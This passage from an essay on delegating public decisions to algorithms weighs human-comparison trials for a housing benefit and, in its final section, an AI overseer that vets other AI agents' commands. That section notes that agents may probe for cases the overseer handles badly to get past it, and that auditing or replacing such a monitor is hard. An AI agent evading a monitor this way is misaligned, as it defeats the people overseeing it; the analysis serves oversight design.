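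Calo and Citron acknowledge that their evidence comes from lawsuits, which tend to expose the worst systems. The Arkansas case also suggests that an agency can avoid losing its expertise. The claimants' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, worked out what the algorithm was doing by comparing its code and handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who came to him for help. The agency could have done the same. Calo and Citron accept that officials could in theory become experts in such tools, and they don't want to ban them. They want agencies to adopt technology only where it adds to what officials can do. One example is software that helped a North Carolina police department identify officers at risk of misconduct.

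A third group would let agencies automate only after testing the system's decisions against human ones. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for manual decision. They doubt that courts can oversee these systems alone. For example, a company that an algorithm wrongly picks for investigation generally can't challenge that choice until the case against it is over. Courts also disagree about when an algorithm counts as a rule that needs public comment. Ho and colleagues go further and argue that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process.

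In the housing agency's trial, caseworkers would decide 5,000 randomly chosen claims, and the system would decide the same claims without its answers taking effect. Suppose the two disagree on 500, and experienced staff find that the system was right in 300 of those and the caseworkers in 200. The system then made 100 fewer mistakes on those claims. The agency might let it approve claims, and a year later let it refuse them if it also did well for each group of claimants. Eligible people would wait longer for money in the meantime. The comparison also misses any error that both make, such as a shared misreading of the statute.

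For benefit claims, delegating in stages seems the best of the three approaches. Coglianese and Lehr disagree with Calo and Citron partly about how well these systems work, which a trial can measure. A trial can't show whether the agency's staff will still understand the rules in ten years. The 5,000 reserved claims also help staff keep that understanding, because they keep caseworkers in practice.

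### When the system writes rules or watches other AI

The same terms work much less well for an AI system that sets the allowance's eligibility rules each year, or one that decides whether other AI agents' commands may run.

| Term | System that writes the rules | System that polices AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal set by parliament | Mostly fails, since choosing who gets help is choosing the goal | Works for clear limits, such as no access to payment records |
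| Closed list | Can limit which rules it may change | Can't cover every kind of misconduct in advance |
| Named official | Works if a minister adopts each rule | Official learns of most decisions afterwards |
| Fixed version | Works | Gives agents time to learn what it misses |
| Reasons and appeal | Public comment has to replace individual appeals | An agent's owner can appeal, but people harmed by a wrong approval may never hear of it |
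| Published overrides | Works | May show others how to get past it |
| End date | Old rules can stay in force | Agents must stop too, or run unwatched |
| Staff in reserve | A small team can draft rules | Far too few people |

Random audits are little use for a system that writes rules. It might make only one important decision a year, so a sample of 299 would take three centuries to collect, and auditors would have no recorded right answer to check each decision against. Coglianese and Lehr themselves expect many rulemaking decisions to need human judgement, because past data were generated under different rules. If a minister must adopt each rule in her own name, the system is only advising her.

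With AI agents, auditors have plenty of decisions to sample, but the dangerous errors may be very rare. To have a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in a million commands, they would have to check about three million. Even that figure assumes errors occur at random. An agent trying to get past the overseer will look for cases the overseer handles badly, so a low average error rate may be a poor guide to how the overseer will handle the next attack. This is a good reason to keep the most serious risk thresholds with people, as Caputo suggests.

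Taking the work back is the hardest. If the agents issue a million commands a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, replacing the overseer would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. The practical alternative is to stop the agents, which an agency can do if they are only writing software. But stopping agents that pay people's rent would leave tenants without money within weeks.
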